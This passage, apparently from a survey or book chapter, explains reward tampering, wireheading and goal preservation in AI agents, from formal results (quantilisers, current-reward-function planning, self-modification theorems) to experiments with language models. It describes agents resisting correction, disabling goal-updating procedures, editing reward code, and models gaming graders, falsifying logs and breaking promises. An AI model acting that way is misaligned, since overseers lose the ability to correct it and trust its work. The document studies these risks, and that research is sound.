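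The average regret of an agent that maximises the true reward then shrinks to zero. The consistency constraint in the previous section had a similar requirement, since the designers had to know of states in which the sensor was intact.

Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations in the laboratory could meet the first condition, and that stories could meet the second, since an agent can hear a story about any situation from almost anywhere. Inferring people's goals from their actions is a borderline case. They imagine two states, which we can call a workshop and a vault. When the robot lets a person choose in the vault, it always perceives the person trying to stay, but half the time they end up in the workshop. The person may like the vault and often fail to stay, or they may want to leave and succeed half the time, with the robot misperceiving their attempts. Both explanations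 predict the same observations, and the person's choices in the workshop don't affect where they go, so the robot learns nothing there. If it thinks misperception is less likely, it stays in the vault permanently, even if the person wanted the workshop.

### Choosing at random among good states

An agent with no second source can still protect itself by not always seeking the state with the highest observed reward. The quantiliser that Everitt and colleagues study does this without imitating people. It visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

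Suppose there are 1,000 states and one is corrupt, and that for any δ at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states are truly worth δ or more. With δ set to about 0.968, roughly 32 states or more pass. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 1 in 32, so the expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. If S is the number of states, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/S), and the average regret is then at most

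1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

The guarantee depends on good states being common. Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisers on a grid of 25 tiles, where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning ended up on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward of at most about 0.03 per step. With four goal tiles, quantilisers earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ. With a single goal tile and δ = 0.8, they averaged 0.05, far below the 0.45 expected from choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt one.

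Most tasks also don't let an agent collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantiliser that picks among policies that get their reward from different states, but they call it unsuitable for practical use. They still expect the idea to help where cheating earns only slightly more reward than doing the task as intended. In one boat-racing game, an agent found it could score about 20% more by circling a lagoon than by winning the race. A quantiliser could give up that 20% and choose among the many ways of winning.

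### Pointing past the message

Evaluations from a trusted place, such as a laboratory, could help the agent tell whether its goal is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Engineers there could tell the agent that a world where the box displays 0.3 and the camera sees 0.9 is worth 0.3, which counts against the hypothesis that the camera's number is the goal. But the agent could still suppose that its goal is to have people in the laboratory say high numbers, and every further evaluation would fit that hypothesis too. The same difficulty arose for Demski's classifier with rooms that people had labelled as full. The theorem about decoupled feedback avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent already knows that a report from a safe state equals the true reward of the state it describes, so the designers have to build that knowledge in.

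Several sources can replace a trusted one only if most of them are right. If everyone evaluating the robot's work mistakes cut glass for diamonds, seven reports are no better than one. The proof also requires the pattern of corruption to stay fixed. An agent that builds a delusion box around itself changes which reports are corrupt, and Everitt and colleagues leave that case open.

A strong enough prior would be enough to make an agent treat reward as standing for something else, even when the reward data don't settle the question. A chess program's rewards fit both the goal of winning and the goal of receiving reward, but the program aims at winning because its prior gives the other goal too little weight to be worth testing. If an agent works among cameras and computers, its designers would have to make it favour what the reward stands for over the reward signal itself before it receives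 any reward.

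## Will an agent with a goal about the world keep that goal?

Even if the designers of the diamond robot give it a function that counts diamonds rather than images or rewards, that function is still software on a machine, and a robot that can handle machines may be able to change it. If the robot rewrote the function to count pebbles, it would stop fetching diamonds, even though its camera still worked and its beliefs were still accurate.

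In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, the companion to their paper on the delusion box, Orseau and Ring (2011) let agents modelled on AIXI rewrite their own code. In this version, the environment can read the code but can't change it. Orseau and Ring devised the Simpleton Gambit to test whether such agents would harm themselves. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way. In return, the agent must make itself unable to do anything from then on except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, since no other choice gives it as much reward.

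An agent with a world-directed goal might accept too. Suppose a robot expects to fetch 40 diamonds in its working life, and a stranger who can read its code promises to put 100 in the room if it replaces its program with one that stands still. If the promise is genuine with probability p, accepting yields 100p diamonds in expectation, so the robot accepts when p is above 0.4. This is a good bargain by the robot's own standard, because keeping its goal and its ability to fetch diamonds is only a means to getting diamonds. Whether an agent gives up its goal when nobody offers it anything in return depends on how it scores the future.

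### Tomorrow's function or today's

Let fₜ be the reward function in force at step t, and sₜ the state at that step. A standard reward-signal maximiser at step k chooses its actions to maximise

E[fₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + fₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + … + fₘ(sₘ)]

It scores each future state by the function that will be in force by then, since that function will produce the reward. The alternative is to maximise

E[fₖ(sₖ₊₁) + fₖ(sₖ₊₂) + … + fₖ(sₘ)]

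Here the agent scores every future state with its current reward function, fₖ. It can't gain by changing fₖ, because fₖ was in place before it chose its action. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation (RF for reward function) and think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it. His Gödel machine, described in 2007, can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal, once it has proved the rewrite is worthwhile.

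A planner of this kind has to apply its current reward function to imagined states. According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post on the same work, most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could be converted to work this way fairly easily, while algorithms without a model may be harder to convert. If the reward comes from a person pressing a button, the designers would also need a program that predicts the person's scores, because a person can't score thousands of imagined futures.

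### The rocks-and-diamonds grid

In the version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid that Everitt and colleagues use to compare the two planners, the reward function has two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each is +1 or −1. The reward at each step is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is a tile on the grid that flips when the agent stands on it. The settings wrongly reward rocks (+1) and penalise diamonds (−1) until the agent visits the user, who stands near the start.

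The table simplifies the grid to one rock and one diamond, and gives the score per step once everything is in place.

| Plan | Settings by then (rock, diamond) | Score by the function then in force | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round the user and fetch the rock | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond setting and fetch both | +1, +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Visit the user, then fetch the diamond | −1, +1 | 1 | −1 |

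The standard agent flips the setting and fetches both. The agent that plans with its present function leaves the setting alone, because a later self that also fetched diamonds would score lower by that function. It avoids the user for the same reason and keeps fetching rocks. The designers want the third plan, which neither agent follows.

### Which agents rewrite themselves?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes agents that can make any change to themselves at any step. It compares three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function they use to score the future and the policy they expect their later selves to follow.

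| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | either policy, with the same result | seeks it | cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | indifferent | damages itself |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will have then | makes only harmless changes | resists correction |

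Their example of a hedonistic agent is a chess program that sends its moves as text and finds a bug in the interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, so no plan can be worth more than

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the maximum is 10. Typing the command achieves this maximum whatever happens on the board, so it is an optimal plan. Afterwards the program has no reason to play well. It might try to stop anyone from changing the function back, like the survival agent of Ring and Orseau, or it might be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt, Filan and colleagues leave open which to expect.

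The ignorant agent scores the future correctly but doesn't account for how a change to its program will change what it does. Suppose the diamond robot can go through a doorway where a magnet will wipe its program. It predicts five diamonds by evening whether or not it goes through, because in both cases it imagines its present policy choosing every later action. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid having its program wiped.

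The realistic agent knows that a wiped robot won't fetch anything, so it stays out of the doorway. The theorem about this agent is that if its initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function, then every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions by that function. If the agent switched to a policy that would choose a suboptimal action after some possible observation, it would do worse after that observation than if it had kept a good policy, and no better after any other. The agent gives every observation some positive probability, so keeping the good policy has a strictly higher expected value, and an optimal agent keeps it.

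The theorem allows useful self-modification. A robot could replace its program with a faster one that makes the same choices, which matters when computing time is limited. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), for example, an agent that fails to produce an action in time gets a default action instead. Designers also don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which would be hard to do without also forbidding useful changes. But the guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach by its own choices, so a new policy might act badly in situations that should never arise.

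Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A Q-learning agent revises its estimates after every step, but the rule that maps its history to its actions stays the same.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, his agent chooses both an action and the policy it will use next. It scores each pair with its present utility function and takes into account what the new policy would do, including any further changes. Call the agent's own policy π*. By definition, π* chooses the pair with the highest value. Hibbard shows that it always chooses to keep itself:

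1. Suppose that after some history π* switches to a different policy, π′. It switches only for a strict gain, so π′ must be worth more than π* from then on.
2. That value is an average over the observations that could come next. So π′ must be worth more than π* after at least one of them.
3. After that observation, π′ would choose a pair worth more than the pair that π* would choose.
4. But π* always chooses the pair worth most, so this is a contradiction.

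The agent therefore never changes its utility function. It can still improve its predictions, because it improves them by reviewing its history, not by choosing a new policy.

The proof makes three assumptions. The first is that the discount factor γ is constant. An agent that discounts in another way may disagree with its later self about how long to wait for a reward, and could then have a reason to restrict its later self's choices even if both have the same utility function.

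Hibbard also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent gets something from the world in exchange for changing its code. The 2016 theorem also excludes it, by assuming that the agent's changes to itself don't affect what it observes.

The third assumption is that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. Hibbard thinks this is reasonable, since an agent has no reason to bother with a change that gains nothing. But Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that his result then holds even for an ignorant agent, which never expects a gain from changing itself. If such an agent breaks ties differently, it may wipe its own program. Their theorem for realistic agents doesn't need this assumption, because any change that leads to worse choices has a strictly lower value.

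Both proofs also assume that the agent can work out what each new program would do. This is hard for a real agent, because the new program may be as complicated as the agent itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that approve a change only if they can find a proof in its favour. Logic limits how far a system can reason about itself. An agent with too much power to trust its own proofs reasons inconsistently and may approve obviously bad changes, while an agent with too little can't approve even obviously good ones. An agent that hasn't learned that the magnet wipes programs will also walk through the doorway, even if it scores the future well.

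### When the goal is wrong

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. The theorem for realistic agents confirms this under its assumptions, but it applies equally to a goal the designers got wrong. For example, the robot in the grid protects a mistaken goal by walking round the user.

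The same reasoning can stop an agent from learning its goal. Suppose the diamond robot starts with a function that counts diamonds, and a separate procedure will replace the function if people say they want rubies. A realistic robot judges the replacement by its current function. After the replacement it would fetch rubies instead of diamonds, so it has a reason to disable the procedure. Dewey's value learner avoids this conflict because its formula already scores each future by what the agent would have learned about its goal in that future.

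An agent may also have reason to stop exploring. Designers often make an agent act at random some of the time so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. If the robot expects 0.6 from a planned step and 0.1 from a random one, and 5% of its steps are random, the random steps lower the average it expects by 0.025 per step. By its present estimates, it would do better to delete the line of code that produces them. If those estimates are wrong, the robot would no longer have the random steps that could reveal the error.

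### To foresee the change or ignore it

An agent that plans with its present reward function can have different aims at different times. For example, it may carry rocks into the goal area all morning, have its reward function corrected at noon, and spend the afternoon carrying the rocks out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and describe two designs for dealing with it.

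The first takes future changes to its reward function into account. It works out what an agent with each possible reward function would do at the last step, then works backwards to the present, so it can calculate how a change of function would affect its later actions. This is the realistic agent again, and in the grid it avoids the user.

An agent of the second design ignores future changes to its function and plans as though it will choose all its later actions with the present one. In the grid, it assumes that it would still fetch the rock after visiting the user, so it values that route at 1, the same as going round. The user is on the shortest route, so the agent walks straight through. The correction then takes effect, and from the next step the agent plans with the right function and fetches the diamond. It doesn't deliberately step on the settings, because it expects to gain nothing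 there.

This second design is essentially the ignorant agent of 2016. Because the robot is indifferent to changes in its reward function, it will walk past a magnet, but it will also let engineers correct it. Suppose a loose cable on the short route would scramble the reward function. The robot that foresees changes takes a detour, and the robot that ignores them doesn't. Each robot would make the same choice if the short route instead led to an engineer with a software update. Neither robot considers whether the designers wanted the change, so the designers have to decide whether protection against accidents matters more than the ability to correct the robot.

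A robot that ignores future changes to its reward function also doesn't prepare for them. If the function rewards rocks today, the robot might crush the diamonds to clear a path, and an update tomorrow to reward diamonds would come too late. The agents described earlier, which treat people's messages as evidence about a fixed goal, can plan for several possible goals. This may make them more careful, but they may also dismiss a genuine correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that an agent learns its goal from people but ignores possible changes to the learning procedure. If the learning went wrong, the designers could switch off the procedure and keep the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

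The claim that the second design has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function depends on two assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The other is that the reward depends on the state and not on the function's settings. The first design needs a further assumption, that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change its function to learn something from the user's reaction.

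Some common learning algorithms may already resemble one design or the other. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes. If somebody regularly overrides the agent in a certain room, SARSA's estimates for that room will reflect this, but Q-learning's may not. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally take changes into account and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them. But both algorithms learn from the reward they receive, so neither plans with its present reward function unless designers add that separately.

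### A stable goal and a false picture

Planning with the present function answers part of Dewey's argument. If the diamond robot uses its original function to score the state of the room, an empty room scores 0 even when a rewritten program is sending a reward of 10. Two futures with identical rewards can therefore get different scores, so the objective is world-directed in one respect, which is that the robot can't satisfy it by changing the scoring function.

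In the grid, that function takes the true positions of the rocks and diamonds as its input. A real counting program takes a camera image, so the current program still gives a 10 to the photograph of ten diamonds. The robot will therefore hang the photograph without changing the program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note this limit in their chess example. They say that a realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but their theorem doesn't rule out that it will alter the chessboard software to receive a high reward without winning. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box without changing its utility function.

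How strong an incentive the robot has to use the photograph depends partly on which camera it steers by. If it steers by the same camera that the program uses to count diamonds, the photograph also blocks the robot's view, which may be a disadvantage. If the counting program uses a separate camera, the robot can make the program miscount and still see where it is going.

Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the reward function's inputs as a separate problem with its own remedies, such as the belief-based rewards described earlier. They also combine the two approaches in one agent, which applies its current reward function to beliefs from its current world model and ignores future changes to either. Under their assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs, provided the function reads the beliefs correctly. They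 give the designs as diagrams and pseudo-code, and leave building practical versions and testing them in environments where an agent could tamper to later work.

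## Do trained policies aim at reward at all?

The agents described so far pursue whatever their formulas score, but a neural network's aims, if it has any, form during training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward is usually not one of those aims.

### How reward changes a network

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network directly and uses no model of the world. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, the training program updates the network by the rule

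θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, α is the step size, and r is the reward that followed action a in situation s. The baseline b is usually an average of recent rewards. The network gave the action probability π(a | s), and moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations if the reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

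Suppose the diamond robot's network has a single parameter, θ, and the robot picks up a diamond with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5. With α = 1 and a baseline of 0.4, a reward of 1 for picking up the diamond raises θ by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which increases the probability to 0.57. A reward of 0 would have lowered the probability to 0.45.

The network never receives the reward of 1. It takes in a camera image and outputs a movement, while a separate program uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, θ. After training, the engineers can stop sending rewards and the robot will act just as before. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, by contrast, finds past rewards in its history and adds up the future rewards it expects. Turner concludes that reward is better understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour than as a score of how good outcomes are.

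### Reward without the task, or the task without reward

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Engineers could test the diamond robot for this by switching off the counting program for a day and installing a button that sends a reward of 10. The robot can then press the button and leave the room empty, or bring in three diamonds and receive no reward. The test measures only behaviour, so a system could count as a reward optimiser without containing any representation of reward.

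Turner expects most trained systems to fetch the diamonds. While the robot was earning its rewards, its network was processing diamonds, doorways and the position of its gripper, so training tied those things to its actions. The network might also have represented the fact that diamonds bring reward, and training might have strengthened that representation. But if the room had blue walls, training might equally have strengthened an interest in blue walls, so Turner asks why anyone should single out reward.

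One argument that trained policies aim at reward is that training selects for systems that get a lot of it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start from a similar ambiguity but warn that an advanced agent may conclude that its goal is the reward signal.

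However, training reinforces the two goals equally only while they lead to the same actions. If the counting program sometimes counts cut glass as diamond, training favours fetching whatever the program counts over fetching diamonds. Turner also notes that a varied set of tasks may help reward-seeking, because skill at mazes is strengthened only in mazes, while attention to reward could be strengthened in both mazes and sonnet-writing. *Physics of RL*, which builds a simple mathematical model of how such patterns emerge, grants that a network could score well without representing reward, by memorising a good action for every training environment. It adds that reward-seeking reasoning has nevertheless appeared in practice.

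Turner also discusses theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, passes the high value of a distant state back to its neighbours, step by step, until it reaches the agent's present state. If people learned this way, he writes, they would have to cross the world for a very rewarding drug they had never tried. The theorems apply only to algorithms that take every state into account, and a real robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

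Finally, a robot that already aims at diamonds has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that the reward would train it to press again and to stop fetching diamonds. The realistic agent in the previous section reasons the same way. This reasoning works only if the aim at diamonds forms first. If the robot bumps into the button early in training, the update rule will make it press more often, so Turner advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do.

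### The premise in dispute

Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, unless perhaps the reward were constant. But he denies that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning, so he rejects the inference from "engineers trained this system on reward" to "this system is a reward-signal maximiser". His reply doesn't refute Dewey's five steps, which start from an agent that is already a reward-signal maximiser, or Ring and Orseau's inequality for the delusion box.

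The reply doesn't show that trained systems have goals about the world, either. The robot, like the network trained on diamonds under a blue lamp, may have learned to pursue anything that went along with its rewards. A designer who controls only the reward can't choose between these aims as long as they coincide. Turner also expects intelligent systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward.

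### Networks that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. The writer Gwern objects that the conclusion fails for planners and may not hold even for the methods Turner kept.

Gwern's main example of a planner is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. It searches through possible continuations of a game and uses a network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The deeper it searches, the more it can replace those estimates with actual wins and losses, so the network's errors matter less. When they are ahead, such programs will give up pieces or territory if that makes the win safer, because only the result counts. Turner answers that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates, not on reward. He says he would agree with Gwern if the search relied mostly on reward.

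Even if Gwern is right about this, AlphaZero's search scores imagined final positions by the rules of the game. In the terms used earlier for the diamond robot, it applies the reward function R to states rather than predicting D, the number a machine will send. Its model includes the board but not the computer that records results, so no plan it evaluates could include altering the record. AlphaZero therefore shows that a reinforcement learner can pursue what its reward function defines rather than the reward signal.

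Gwern's other objection is that a simple training method can produce a network that does its own learning. For example, REINFORCE can train a plain network to pull the left lever of a two-lever slot machine when only that lever pays. If the right lever starts paying instead after training, the network will keep pulling left. But if the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and was trained while the paying lever occasionally changed, it will respond to a new change by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching, even though its parameters stay fixed.

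This can take only a few pulls. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20%, and the odds that they have just swapped are 1 to 500. A failure on the lever that had been good is four times as likely if a swap has happened. Four failures in a row multiply the odds by 256, to about 1 to 2. A fifth raises the multiplier to 1,024 and the odds to about 2 to 1, so a network that has learned to track these odds will switch levers after the fifth failure.

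Such a network is much more like the agents of 2011, because rewards are among its inputs and affect what it does next. It shows that we can't infer what a trained network pursues from the update rule alone. But Turner's test doesn't work on this network, because its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward.

A system can also select for reward without any network aiming at it. If a program collects ten answers from a language model and returns the one an automatic grader scores highest, the program optimises the score even if the language model doesn't aim at it.

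### Cheating on a task and seizing the signal

Language models often exploit flaws in how engineers grade them, a practice known as reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program may tailor it to the specific tests the grader runs. Many people took this as evidence against Turner. He replied in a later essay that the term covers two things. A model can find an unintended way to satisfy the grader, or it can try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by changing how the reward is computed. He thinks people have observed almost entirely the first kind, and his original essay made no claim about that kind.

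Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that a system, like a person, learns what reward is only after it has formed other aims. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen reward-seeking from the start, and Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser. That prediction would be wrong only if a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

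His distinction leaves out an intermediate case, in which a system might care about the grader's verdict rather than the task or the number in the computer's memory. Most of the recent experiments are relevant to this possibility.

### Early experiments

The classic demonstration that a trained agent can pursue something other than reward comes from CoinRun, a video game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and others rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent could run past it and miss the reward.

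This fits Turner's view well, since the agent had learned to respond to something that accompanied reward. The experiment separates the coin from the position and shows which one steers the agent, but it can't show whether the position is a final goal. An agent that wanted reward, and wrongly believed the right-hand end would bring it, would run the same way. That description seems far-fetched for a small network, but it wouldn't be for a language model.

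In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested directly for reward tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It changed that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, but it would also fit a model that wanted reward and either seldom noticed the opportunity or expected to be caught. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so it also couldn't show whether a goal was final or instrumental.

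### When a model grades itself

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two language models full control of their reward. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy.
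- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Part of the inflation was overconfidence, since Llama's self-grade exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 even when the grade did not affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. On film reviews, where correct answers are clearer, the self-grade exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition.

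Africa and Ting also prove that an ideal planner in this position would always inflate its grades, just as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner uses a delusion box when it is sure the box exists. But the update rule explains the result without assuming any planning. High grades came with high rewards, so training made high grades more likely. The quality of the answer did not affect the reward, so training did not favor better answers. Mistral still reached 0.75 accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

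The comparison with the honest condition therefore shows that control of the reward causes inflation, but not that either model aimed at reward, whether for its own sake or as a means. To test that, the experimenters would have had to change what the trained models believed about the reward and see whether their behaviour changed accordingly.

### Models that reason about their graders

There is also evidence from language models that write out their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of its reasoning model o3 after reinforcement learning for capability but before any safety training. As the reinforcement learning progressed, the model reasoned more about how someone might be rewarding, grading or monitoring it, even in scenarios where its reasoning did not get longer overall. It also searched more often for the grader it assumed existed.

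A network can come to represent reward even though the update rule doesn't require it to. Højmark and colleagues cite two Anthropic results that also suggest this. A monitor that reads internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

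Written reasoning is harder to interpret once safety training has begun. In one scenario, where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model. Falsification and similar misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another scenario, with an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in the first scenario had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down the old ones. OpenAI also concedes that it may be hard to decide whether such reasoning serves a final goal or an instrumental one.

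### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to test a model's motives without relying on its written reasoning. A model that does what its grader rewards will behave like one that does what its developers want as long as the grader and the developers agree. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and about the developers.

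They did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the measure was

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second

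A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe the grader and another party wanting different things, because when they described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

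They then applied the method to four stages of o3's capability training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in the grader's favour grew over training, while gaps between other pairs, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. A general increase in deference to authority would have widened those gaps too.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't complete its coding task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps changes near 0% and 100% from looking too small.

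| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though, according to the documents, the leadership wanted the task done. So it wasn't simply determined to finish its task. The documents alone don't explain the large gap, because they had much less effect on the early model.

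One case comes close to the reward optimiser that Turner described. A late o3 model was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. This answer met the grader's criterion but failed the task. But nobody was sending a reward at the time, and in these tests the model wasn't trying to change the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, and their grader may be a program used in training, a test or a monitor. Their method can show whether a model follows the grader's criteria or the user's request, but not whether it aims at the grader's approval or at the number that the approval produces.

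The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to adjust the documents a good deal before the method worked reliably. More capable models may also recognize that they are being tested. When the researchers stated a grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

### What training on hacks leaves behind

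If reward strengthens only particular habits, a model trained to cheat on tests should learn ways of cheating and little more. Højmark and colleagues checked this with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to alter the files that tested their work. The gap in favour of the grader's preference on Python comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The study's invented documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned. In gpt-oss-120b at least, training seems to have made the model broadly ready to do what graders like.

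In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding a model for hacks can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. The effect was weaker when the training instructions presented the hacks as acceptable. This supports part of Turner's case, since similar rewards produced different dispositions depending on how the model interpreted what it was doing. But the misbehaviour could come from a desire for reward, a changed view of what kind of system it is, or some other aim, so the result doesn't show whether reward was a final goal.

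Turner suggested that a system with established values would avoid being trained out of them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether an earlier commitment protects a model from such training. They taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained it in coding environments that rewarded gaming. They measured the effect on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating.

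Without the rules, the model's rate of cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the rules did not reduce it. But on written tasks unlike the coding environments, they still cheated less than the original model did after the same training. This is roughly what we would expect from the update rule, since behavior should change most in situations like those where the rewards arrived. The models were small, and a more far-sighted one might protect its values better. The experiment measured the models' behavior and did not determine their motives.

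### Reward as an end or as a means

Even a model that reliably follows its grader may want something other than reward. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. This AI has reason to seek deployment with a lot of influence, because it could then bring about more paperclips. If high scores lead to deployment, it will pursue high scores, so training may well select for it. Its final goal is about the world and reward is only a means, but during training it looks just like a system that wants reward for its own sake.

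Reward is one of several final goals that would usually lead a system to try to score well in training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a wider family that also includes systems that want each individual action reinforced and systems that want to be deployed regardless of the reward they get.

Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't separate final from instrumental reward-seeking. They point out that the two should lead to different behavior when a grader can no longer affect anything the system cares about, because a system that seeks reward as a means then has no reason to satisfy the grader. One could test for this by using the same kind of invented documents to convince a model that nobody will train it again or act on its scores, and then measuring the gap again. If the gap disappeared, reward had probably been a means. If it remained, the model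 might want the grader's approval for its own sake, be following a habit from training, or not have believed the documents.

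## How can people and animals, who learn from reward, want things in the world?

People and other animals also learn from reward. Their brains strengthen behavior that led to food, warmth or approval, much as a training program strengthens a network's successful actions. Yet people say they want to prove theorems or see their children flourish, not just to have active reward systems. If they are right about themselves, a creature can learn from reward and still have goals about the world. But the rats that worked for an electric current to the brain suggest that an animal can also come to pursue the activation of its reward system instead.

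### The experience machine

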